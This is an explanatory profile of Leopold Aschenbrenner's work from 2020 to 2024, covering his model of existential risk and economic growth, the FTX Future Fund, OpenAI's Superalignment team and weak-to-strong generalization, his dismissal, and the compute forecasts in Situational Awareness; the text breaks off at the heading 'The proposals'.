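# Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2020 to 2024: from the economics of existential risk to Situational Awareness

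## What did the 2020 paper say about economic growth and existential risk?

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a writer and investor, trained in economics, best known for his forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). In 2022 he worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, and in 2023 he joined a safety research team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Later that year he published a series of essays on AI, *Situational Awareness*, and founded an investment fund of the same name. His earlier work was in growth economics. He drafted the paper "Existential Risk and Growth" in 2019, while a student at Columbia University. The Global Priorities Institute, a centre for philosophy and economics at Oxford, issued it as a working paper in 2020.

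The paper grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to figure out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Aschenbrenner presented the draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, on the movement's online forum as a summer research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied such risks. Philip Trammell, an economist at the Global Priorities Institute, supervised the work and later became its co-author. Economists noticed the paper early. Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog, published the abstract in September 2019 in a post titled *Existential risk and growth*.

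Technology has made people rich, but it has also given them nuclear weapons and the means to engineer pathogens. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argued that the risk that humanity destroys itself first rises with growth and later falls, so faster growth is more dangerous for a while but safer over the whole of history. The equations and figures below come from version 0.5 of the paper, a September 2019 draft (Aschenbrenner, 2019, *Existential Risk and Growth*). The draft's abstract ends with a warning that catastrophe may be impossible to avert, which the 2020 abstract leaves out.

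### How the model works

Everyone in the model economy has one of four jobs. Workers make either consumption goods or safety goods, and scientists look for ideas that make one or the other kind of worker more productive. Safety goods are a broad class, running from pollution control and laboratory containment to nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Total consumption, C, adds to the danger, because it brings more emissions, more hazardous biotechnology and more powerful AI. Total safety output, H, reduces it. Between them they set the hazard rate δ, which is the probability per year that an existential catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet:

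δ = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here k is a constant, ε (epsilon) measures how strongly consumption raises the hazard, and β (beta) how strongly safety lowers it.

The probability that civilisation survives in the long run is exp(−area), where the area is that under the curve of the hazard over all future years. An area of 1 leaves a 37% chance of survival and an area of 2 leaves 14%. If the hazard settles at any level above zero, however low, the area grows without limit and the probability of survival is zero. A permanent halt to growth therefore reduces the chance of survival to zero in the model, because it freezes the hazard at its current level.

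If the economy doubles while the split between consumption and safety stays the same, C and H both double, and the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε − β). With the values Aschenbrenner used in his simulation, ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, the factor is 2^0.1, a rise of about 7%. So the difference ε − β measures how risk grows with the size of the economy. Aschenbrenner thought it was probably positive. Output and man-made danger both grew enormously over the past century, even though the share of effort going into safety seems to have risen from close to nothing a century or two ago. If risk rose despite that extra effort, consumption must affect risk more strongly than safety spending does. He admitted that he had found no good data on safety spending, and the inference also depends on the two exponents having stayed fixed over that period.

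Wealth can bend the curve. An extra unit of consumption is worth less to people the more they already consume. Its worth at consumption c is c^(−γ), so a higher γ (gamma) makes it fall faster. When γ is greater than 1, the enjoyment that consumption can add to a year of life has a ceiling, so a rich person gains little from buying more but still loses everything by dying. In the simulation, people today value a year of life at four times a year's consumption, for example $80,000 for someone who consumes $20,000. With γ = 1.5, doubling consumption to $40,000 raises the ratio to about 6.5 and the value of a year to about $260,000. So people move workers, and later scientists, out of consumption and into safety. They do this without any special concern for distant generations; the public in the simulation discounts the future at 2% a year.

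For a long time, economic growth raises the hazard more than the shift into safety lowers it. Later the shift into safety has the larger effect, and the hazard declines towards zero. Aschenbrenner named this path the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, economists' hypothesis that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. The hump in the curve gives an economic interpretation of the "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's name for a period in which humanity has the means to destroy itself. In Aschenbrenner's version, people are already rich enough to have built those means but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection.

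Wealth does not always come to the rescue. Imagine that nearly everyone already works on safety. Safety output per person can then grow only as fast as new ideas allow, which in the long run is αλ/(1 − φ) times the rate of population growth, n. (α is how much ideas raise output, λ how much extra scientists add to discovery, and φ how far past discoveries help or hinder the next one.) This progress pulls the growth rate of the hazard down by β × αλ/(1 − φ) × n. Meanwhile a growing population, with consumption per head held steady, pushes it up by (ε − β) × n. The push beats the pull whenever

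(ε − β)/β > αλ/(1 − φ)

and catastrophe is then certain, unless people let consumption sink until life is no longer worth living. In the simulation the left side is 0.33. Aschenbrenner took a range of 0.5 to 2 for the right side from earlier work by the economists Charles Jones and Paul Romer, so escape is possible, though not by much: moving ε from 0.4 to 0.45 would bring the left side up to the bottom of that range. He called the hopeless case "surprisingly possible" and then set it aside, partly because nothing anyone does would matter in it.

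| How risk responds to size | Share of effort on safety stays fixed | Planner adjusts, γ at most 1 | Planner adjusts, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard falls to zero | Hazard falls to zero |
| ε moderately above β | Hazard grows without limit | Hazard settles above zero; catastrophe certain | Hazard rises, then falls to zero |
| (ε − β)/β above αλ/(1 − φ) | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

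The argument for growth concerns the middle row and its last column. Most estimates of γ from asset prices and labour supply are above 1, but there is much less evidence for the claim about ε and β.

### Thirty years of faster growth

Aschenbrenner set today's hazard in the simulation at 0.1% a year, a common benchmark in climate economics. He had about 95% of workers producing consumption goods and consumption per head growing at around 1% a year. On this path, the chance of surviving from today onward is 19.3%. The area under the hazard curve is therefore about 1.65, equivalent to 1,650 years at today's rate.

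He then raised population growth from 1% to 2% for thirty years. People are the source of ideas in this model, so making the population about a third larger makes everyone richer sooner, and permanently. The hazard rises faster at first. Aschenbrenner noted that even hundreds of years later, someone looking at the data would conclude that growth had made the world more dangerous. But the turn towards safety also comes sooner, the area under the hazard curve shrinks to about 1.57, and the probability of survival rises to 20.8%.

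The gain depends on the extra wealth being permanent. In a second run, population grew at 2% for forty years and then not at all for forty, which brought it back to its old path. The chance of survival fell by 0.17 percentage points, because people lived through the extra danger and were no richer afterwards. A slump followed by a recovery slightly raises the chance of survival.

Aschenbrenner did not offer these numbers as a forecast, and they depend heavily on the starting assumption. If he had kept the shape of the risk curve but halved its height, the probability of survival would have been about 44%. He defended the direction of the result, which is hard to test because the hump in risk takes many centuries to pass under his parameters. Rising risk today is therefore consistent with both his theory and the view that growth is simply dangerous.

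The draft also compares making people richer with persuading them to discount the future less, which is what philosophers who worry about the far future usually argue for. With γ = 1.5, doubling consumption raises the demand for safety by as much as cutting the discount rate from 2% to 1.41%, and with γ = 2 by as much as cutting it to 1%. Aschenbrenner made this a theme of "Securing Posterity", a 2020 essay for general readers. In a passage excerpted by the blog Thingfinder (2020), he wrote that making people richer can achieve much of what longtermists try to achieve by changing values. The essay's slogan was "it is stagnation that is risky". In a forum discussion headed *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one reader asked what follows if humanity is at the start of the hump in risk and the peak, perhaps advanced AI, is very high. Stopping growth might then be better than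 continuing to grow. In the model, stopping still leads to certain catastrophe, but if the hazard is low enough, that catastrophe could be a very long way off. A measure that counts only permanent survival leaves out the value of that extra time.

### One planner for the whole world

In the model, a single planner makes all the choices, including how many people work on safety, to maximise the welfare of a typical person. Carl Shulman, an existential risk researcher who reportedly took a role at Aschenbrenner's fund years later, argued that this assumed away nearly all of the problem. He was commenting on *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, Ben Snodin's 2020 critique of the paper. Shulman wrote that the same planner would spend nothing on nuclear war, so there would be no arsenals, and would have invested enough after SARS to stop COVID-19. In the real world, each state, politician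 and voter bears only a small share of the harm from a global catastrophe, so each spends too little to prevent it. States also fear one another. A government afraid of conquest will pay for dangerous weapons and risky technology however rich its citizens are, and in that case the level of consumption does not decide the outcome.

Aschenbrenner had anticipated part of this. He granted in the draft that protection against existential risk is a global public good and that real societies are unlikely to provide the right amount. He kept the planner for two reasons. First, nobody can predict which institutions will exist over the coming centuries, but they will at least aim at the optimal allocation. Second, even perfect institutions have to answer to an impatient public, so the planner's path shows the best that such a public will support.

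Those reasons deal with underspending better than with rivalry. A society that spends too little on safety may still spend more as it grows richer, so the risk curve turns down late. A society in an arms race may spend part of its new wealth on increasing the danger, and then nothing in the model makes the curve turn down. One reply to Shulman on the forum argued that impatience was a much larger cause of neglect than national selfishness. The United States might spend ten times as much on safety if it valued foreigners equally, but many orders of magnitude more if it stopped discounting the future. The counterargument was that patient rivals have more to fight over, because they care about controlling the whole future, and that some scientists had urged preventive war for such long-run reasons during the American nuclear monopoly. The two sides did not settle how much of the total risk comes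 from conflict and how much from ordinary carelessness in pursuit of profit.

Snodin mainly doubted the hazard equation. The exponents ε and β could change as technology matures, or society could shift its consumption towards safer goods. As an example, he cited the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on an unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities) divides more easily among many people than work on a safe one, and gains more from extra computing power. If so, slower growth is safer for a reason the equation leaves out. Snodin concluded that the paper should shift a reader's views "a bit, but not much", but he listed four results as robust. Richer people would optimally spend more on protecting their future. A time of perils can arise from simple assumptions, without many guesses about particular technologies. Letting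 the share of effort on safety adjust optimally, instead of holding it fixed, can make a real difference to risk. And if growth is more or less inevitable, and either always raises risk or always lowers it but we don't know which, society might as well speed it up, because humanity is doomed anyway if growth raises risk.

The philosopher David Thorstad considered the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but rejected it. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum digest of his work, he objected that the model treats consumption as the driver of risk, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Readers of Aschenbrenner's forum post had raised a similar point using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn that may hold a fatal one. In this comparison, drawing faster brings the fatal ball sooner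 but doesn't change the odds of drawing it.

### The versions with Trammell

By 2024 Trammell was a co-author and the model was largely new. In July 2024 the Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of working papers, published evaluations by the economists Seth Benzell and Ioannis Bournakis. Manheim, Bournakis and colleagues (2024) summarized them in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. The economics index RePEc also lists a response from Aschenbrenner and Trammell.

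The December 7, 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, begins with a model that has no planner and no economy. The yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, and technology passes through each level once. Each level adds to the cumulative hazard by its yearly hazard multiplied by the years spent there. Moving through every level twice as fast therefore halves the cumulative hazard, whether the next technologies are safer or more dangerous than the present ones. If the cumulative hazard is infinite, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because catastrophe is certain either way. The paper gives the example of a world returned to 1924, where the yearly hazard might be lower than today's but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

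This first argument gives no reason to expect that later technology will be safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner reintroduce the planner. Technology now grows at a steady 2% a year regardless of population, and the planner decides how much of the possible consumption to give up for safety. Early on the planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rate rises. Past a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to give up consumption and the hazard rate falls, fast enough for survival if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner replace the old condition for unavoidable catastrophe with the assumption that a society could lower the hazard rate by holding consumption constant and putting all further gains into safety.

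Their simulation again starts from a hazard of 0.1% a year today, but the hazard peaks only about 25 years from now and the chance of survival is about 65%, compared with 19.3% in the 2019 simulation. The change does not reflect better measurements of the world. They chose several parameters partly so that the peak would show clearly on a graph. A sudden ten-year leap in technology adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival. Permanently doubling the speed of progress would halve the area under the hazard curve, which is about 0.43, and raise the chance of survival from 65% to roughly 81%, before counting any change in policy.

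Trammell and Aschenbrenner also work out where the argument fails. One case is the urn, in which developing technology is itself dangerous. If the hazard rises with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta), doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level of technology but multiplies the yearly hazard there by 2^ζ, so total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). When ζ is 1, speed does not change total risk, as the forum readers had said. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk. An optimal planner responds to the added danger with more caution, which widens the range in which speed still helps. But that result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than measures each laboratory has to buy for itself, such as protective equipment.

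The other case is bad policy, in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of technology. In the paper's example, the hazard is technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the area under the hazard curve is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the area is infinite and the chance falls to zero. This is close to a mathematical version of Shulman's complaint, and the authors accept that a severe and lasting policy failure can reverse their conclusion. They add that the paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

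In the version of December 23, 2025, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reframe the question and criticise earlier work for treating stagnation as perfectly safe. If some risky technology already exists, stagnation is risky too, and total risk is lowest at some particular rate of progress. They find that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Faster progress raises consumption and lowers risk until it reaches that rate, after which it raises both. Commentators who favour growth welcomed the paper. The newsletter Faster, Please! discussed it in *AI acceleration* under the subtitle "the solution to AI risk", which goes further than the result. A positive safest rate means only that stopping altogether is not the safest option. Whether AI development is now below or above that rate depends on how much danger comes from speed itself and how well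 governments respond, and the model takes both as given.

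## How did he come to work on AI alignment, and why did OpenAI dismiss him?

After Columbia, Aschenbrenner did economics research at Oxford and elsewhere, then spent most of 2022 working at the FTX Future Fund. The fund opened that February with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its launch post, *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), lists four team members: Nick Beckstead as chief executive, Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. They planned to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*.

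The team wanted to spend quickly and to reach people whom large funders usually miss. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), Aschenbrenner and Beckstead offered outside grantmakers their own budgets, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars. By June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received 76 of them but only $20 million, compared with $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophe and $34 million for effective altruism itself. One AI grant gave a Cornell mathematician $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers or users intend. In September, in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), the team launched a contest on the future of AI with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million.

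FTX collapsed in November 2022. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants, that they doubted the integrity of the business that had financed them, and that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. In a Fortune profile, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, Goldman (2025) reported that some of the fund's money had in effect come from FTX customers' accounts, and that there is no evidence that anyone on the fund's staff knew. Aschenbrenner later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had known Bankman-Fried was reckless and intolerant of disagreement, but had not known he was a fraud. The two had fallen out over biosecurity grants that Aschenbrenner thought were poor value.

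### Two essays on alignment

In March 2023 Aschenbrenner published an essay called "Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment". It concerns how to align AI systems too capable for humans to check their work directly, a problem he called scalable alignment and OpenAI soon called superalignment. Companies train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future model proposes 100,000 lines of code that no human can follow, the raters can't tell whether it is safe, so they can't train the model to write safe code.

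Aschenbrenner argued that hardly anyone was working on AI alignment. He accepted an estimate of about 300 full-time alignment researchers and guessed that at least 100,000 people worked on machine learning, since 30,000 had attended a single conference in 2021. That ratio of roughly 1 to 300 somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because many of those 100,000 people do nothing to bring AGI closer. He also gave figures for OpenAI, a company that was trying to build AGI, where about 7 of some 400 employees were researchers on scalable alignment.

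He was just as critical of the research itself. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, was pursuing mathematical proofs, although nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments. Others were trying to reverse engineer neural networks, which Aschenbrenner thought valuable but too slow if AGI was near. He dismissed abstract work on decision theory as too far from real systems. The AI companies' own plan was to extend RLHF as far as it would go, then use AI systems to help supervise smarter ones. He considered this the most plausible plan but still called it "underwhelmingly unambitious". It relied on improvising at the critical moment and might leave developers unsure whether their system was safe.

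Even so, he thought the problem could be solved. He argued that the effort spent on alignment so far wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, so the failure to find a solution was almost no evidence that it couldn't be found. Models had also become good enough to experiment on. His example was a method for detecting whether a model is being honest without relying on human judgements of its answers. He expected fast progress, as with the COVID-19 vaccines, if the best machine-learning researchers worked on the problem with billions in funding.

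Some readers disputed his optimism. One argued that people, companies and countries are not aligned with each other, so no AI could be aligned with all of them, and that believing a solution is coming encourages companies to continue when they should stop. The first point doesn't address Aschenbrenner's goal, which was an AI that does what its operator asks, whoever that is. Another reader similarly replied that an AI aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would be an acceptable outcome. The worry about false confidence is harder to answer, because nobody can show in advance that a problem is solvable. A different objection was that in a long chain of AI systems, each aligning its successor, every step might look sound while the goals drift beyond recognition, much as human concerns have drifted from those of humans' fish ancestors. This objection applies directly to the companies'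 plan to use AI to align smarter AI.

*Want to win the AGI race?*, a companion essay by Aschenbrenner, addressed people who cared more about speed, or about beating China, than about safety. He predicted that society would not let companies deploy AI systems it did not trust. In February 2020 he had despaired that nobody was paying attention to COVID-19, and weeks later the United States locked down. He expected the reaction to AGI to be just as clumsy and intense. He argued that even without a fear of extinction, businesses could not use a superhuman model widely unless they were sure it would obey the law. Alignment might therefore limit the deployment of AGI, and "probably not" would be a poor answer when people asked whether a system would go haywire. He added that alignment would still be worth a great deal of money if it turned out to be a major barrier in only half of the possible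 futures.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by its co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Aschenbrenner was an early member. He told Patel that the team's task was to find the successor to RLHF, and that OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power and set a four-year planning horizon. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner also took up a stalled proposal to mark ChatGPT's text so that others could recognise it as machine-written.

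The team's best-known experiment came out in December 2023, with Aschenbrenner as one of ten primary authors. Nobody can yet test how humans would supervise a superhuman model, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained the large model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

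The large model might simply copy the small one's mistakes. The hope is that it already understands the task from its earlier training on text, so that poor labels are enough to show it what is wanted. Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The student is the large model trained on the weak labels, and the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%. The student gains 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

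The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The student models outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped | PGR with that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as ethics and common sense | About 25% with the weakest supervisor and largest student; often above 50% with better supervisors | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers | Nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and largest student |
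| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors; above 40% when the models are close in size | Going through models of intermediate size | Higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Further training on the conversations, with the ratings removed | Some 10 to 20 points higher |

The method did worst on the last row, which matters most for alignment because RLHF depends on a model that predicts human preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF alone would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

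They also found that when the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished its first pass through the data, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct answers, which nobody will have for a superhuman model. The confidence reward reduced the copying on language tasks. More surprisingly, larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones did.

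That last result may not carry over to humans and superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues pointed out that future models may be very good at imitating human errors because they will have learned from so much human writing, whereas the large models in the experiments had no such practice at imitating small ones. Those large models had also probably seen humans discuss many of the test tasks during training, which makes the knowledge easier to draw out. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any human text. The researchers offered their methods as evidence that progress was possible and did not recommend using them in practice.

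*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports part of this picture, proving that for some tasks and under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.20. The paper traces the main limits to the training objective and the teacher. Even a very capable student needs a teacher that is accurate on new examples and whose confidence matches its accuracy, and too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student worse.

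The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and that Leike resigned days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In a statement reprinted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that they took their role very seriously. The team dissolved, and by the end of the month Altman was leading a new Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune (2024).

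Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had used the 20% promise to recruit people and then not kept it. In his view, the promise existed because some product would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research, and that is what happened. If he is right, the episode counts against his essay from the year before, in which he argued that companies racing to build AGI should invest heavily in alignment out of self-interest. OpenAI apparently judged that working on its next product served its interests better.

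### The dismissal

Aschenbrenner had already left by then. In April 2024 The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI had fired him and Pavel Izmailov, his co-author on the weak-to-strong paper, for allegedly leaking information. The reporters did not know what the two had allegedly leaked. They described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

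In the interview with Patel, released that June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had written it in 2023, a couple of months after the Superalignment launch, and sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal practice at the time and that he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sending it. When he asked what in the document was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He saw nothing secret in that, because the company had already announced its four-year horizon.

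He believed that an earlier memo had done more damage. It called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or key research secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, and a few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. By his account, human resources then gave him a formal warning, and someone in that department told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. When OpenAI fired him, he said, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

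Before he was fired, a company lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner, who said the questions covered his views on AGI and government, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done during the attempt to remove Altman. He was one of the few employees who hadn't signed the letter supporting Altman. The company then searched his files and found the document. It also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he hadn't remembered whom he had sent it to, and objected to his telling outsiders that AGI would become a government project. He turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he didn't want to sign the agreement attached to it. That left him free to talk, though he also had new essays and an investment firm to promote in the interview where he gave this account.

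OpenAI did not respond when Transformer published *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* the day after the interview. It replied a month later to the New York Times, whose story also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. She did not describe the leak in her published remarks.

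Both sides accept that he raised concerns about security and that OpenAI gave leaking as its reason for firing him. He doesn't deny sending the document to outsiders, but he disputes that it was confidential. The two sides also disagree about whether the memo contributed to the dismissal. Bourgeois's wording can be partly reconciled with his account. A company can welcome a concern and still punish the employee for bypassing management to raise it, and a past warning can make a penalty heavier even though the penalty is for a later offence. But if OpenAI did tell him that the memo turned a warning into a dismissal, her statement is misleading at best.

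In his account, the lawyer questioned him before anyone found the document, which suggests that something else prompted the inquiry. It could have been his politics inside the company, as he suspected, or a wider hunt for leaks, since Izmailov lost his job at the same time. Former colleagues' recollections don't settle the matter. One OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was never afraid to "piss off the higher-ups", and Aschenbrenner conceded that he had not always been diplomatic. Two people also told Goldman that they had overheard him disclose at a party how many AI chips OpenAI had. He and the other man in the conversation both denied it through representatives, and Goldman reported that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the firing.

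Neither side has published the memo, the warning, the planning document or a dismissal letter. It is also unclear which security incident prompted him to go to the board. The New York Times linked his memo to a breach in early 2023, when a hacker copied details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum. OpenAI's executives did not tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another country's government, so they did not treat the breach as a national security matter or report it to the FBI. But according to a longer version of Bourgeois's statement, in Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*, OpenAI dealt with that breach and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined the company. He described an incident that happened while he worked there, weeks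 after he wrote the memo. According to a correction to the podcast transcript, an item once linked at that point was not the incident he meant. Either another incident has never become public, or one of the two accounts has the dates wrong.

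## What did Situational Awareness predict and propose, and how has it held up?

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, about 160 pages of essays on where AI was heading (Aschenbrenner, 2024). In it he described what he thought was the single most likely course of the decade. By 2027, AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher, which was his test for AGI. AI would then speed up AI research, and by 2030 there would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in nearly all intellectual work. The US government would take charge at some point between AGI and superintelligence. He expected to be wrong about some important parts, but thought it better to be concrete.

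### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner counted progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute. This is the computation used to train a model, adjusted upward for algorithms that get more from each unit of it. The computation behind leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, mostly because companies were spending more. Algorithms had improved at about the same rate. Researchers had measured that rate for image recognition between 2012 and 2021. The research group Epoch AI found a similar one for language models, with wider error margins, and the leading companies no longer published their gains. Together the two trends give:

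0.5 + 0.5 = 1 order of magnitude a year

4 years × 1 = 4 orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold

Aschenbrenner's best guess for the end of 2027 was higher, at about five orders of magnitude (100,000-fold), with a range of three to six. The range adds two to three orders from bigger computers to one to three from better algorithms. The starting date may account for much of the gap between four and five. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 but finished training in August 2022. From August 2022 to the end of 2027 is 5.3 years, which at one order a year gives a little over five orders.

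OpenAI's models had gained 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner compared the change in ability to a preschooler becoming a smart high-school student, and argued that another gain of that size could well produce an expert. This is the least supported step in the forecast, because effective compute measures what goes into a model and doesn't show what abilities another five orders of magnitude will produce. He conceded that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed", but pointed to the poor record of people who had bet against deep learning. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, the best score rose from about 5% in 2021 to 50% a year later and over 90% by 2024.

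The sum also leaves out what he called "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it work through a problem step by step. The evaluation group METR had found that GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of agent tasks in its raw form, 20% as OpenAI first released it, and nearly 40% with further training, tools and supporting software. Aschenbrenner thought that giving models more time to think could bring another large gain. At 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equaled a few minutes of human thought, while millions would equal months. Three months after the essays appeared, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

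In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the website Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the 2027 date rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The most doubtful is probably that companies will have enough text to train models on, a problem Aschenbrenner acknowledged. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens, and a lightly cleaned copy of much of the internet held only about 30 trillion. He argued that models learn from text inefficiently, as if skimming a maths textbook once, whereas a student reads a few pages, tries some problems, fails and tries again. He expected companies to find ways for models to learn more like the student, but saw "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

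He also argued that AGI will probably arrive this decade or else take much longer. Companies can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending a hundred billion only once, and chips can specialise for AI only once. He therefore expected growth of about ten orders of magnitude over the 2020s and much slower growth after the early 2030s. In his view, even someone with no idea how many orders of magnitude AGI requires should put a lot of probability on the years of fastest growth.

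### From AGI to superintelligence

The second essay, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, covers what Aschenbrenner expected to follow AGI. He estimated that by 2027 there would be enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He assumed tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour, and 33,000 tokens of output per dollar. Together, the chips would produce around a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the chips would match nearly 200 million people. He then set aside half the chips for experiments, leaving enough for about 100 million.

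Automated researchers would not have to wait for better robots, because AI research happens on computers. Human researchers were finding half an order of magnitude of algorithmic improvement a year. Automated ones working ten times as fast would find five orders of magnitude in a year, which is a decade's worth of progress and as large as the whole gain Aschenbrenner expected between GPT-4 and AGI. He called the estimate conservative because it assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, as it would if the speed of research grew as the sixth root of effort.

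But researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and automating the researchers does not add any. Past some point, extra researchers might only wait for experiments to finish. Aschenbrenner considered this the most important bottleneck. He argued that automated researchers would use the same machines far more efficiently by testing ideas on small models, choosing experiments well and catching bugs beforehand. Colleagues at AI companies had told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the computation for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10.

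The most compelling counterargument Aschenbrenner had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading companies, which is hard to explain if research effort matters so much. The tenfold estimate looks too high if the reason is that academics lack computing power, but not if they work on different problems and don't know the companies' methods.

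Partial automation would help much less than full automation. If AI did 70% of a researcher's work instantly, the other 30% would still take as long as before, and research would go only 3.3 times faster. A tenfold speed-up would require automating 90%. Aschenbrenner thought automating the last part of the job might take another year or two, which would move the tenfold acceleration to 2028 and superintelligence to the end of the decade. He also accepted that ideas get harder to find. But he argued that research effort had never needed to grow nearly a millionfold to keep progress steady, so it would be a strange coincidence if automation added just enough effort to keep progress at its old pace.

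### The proposals

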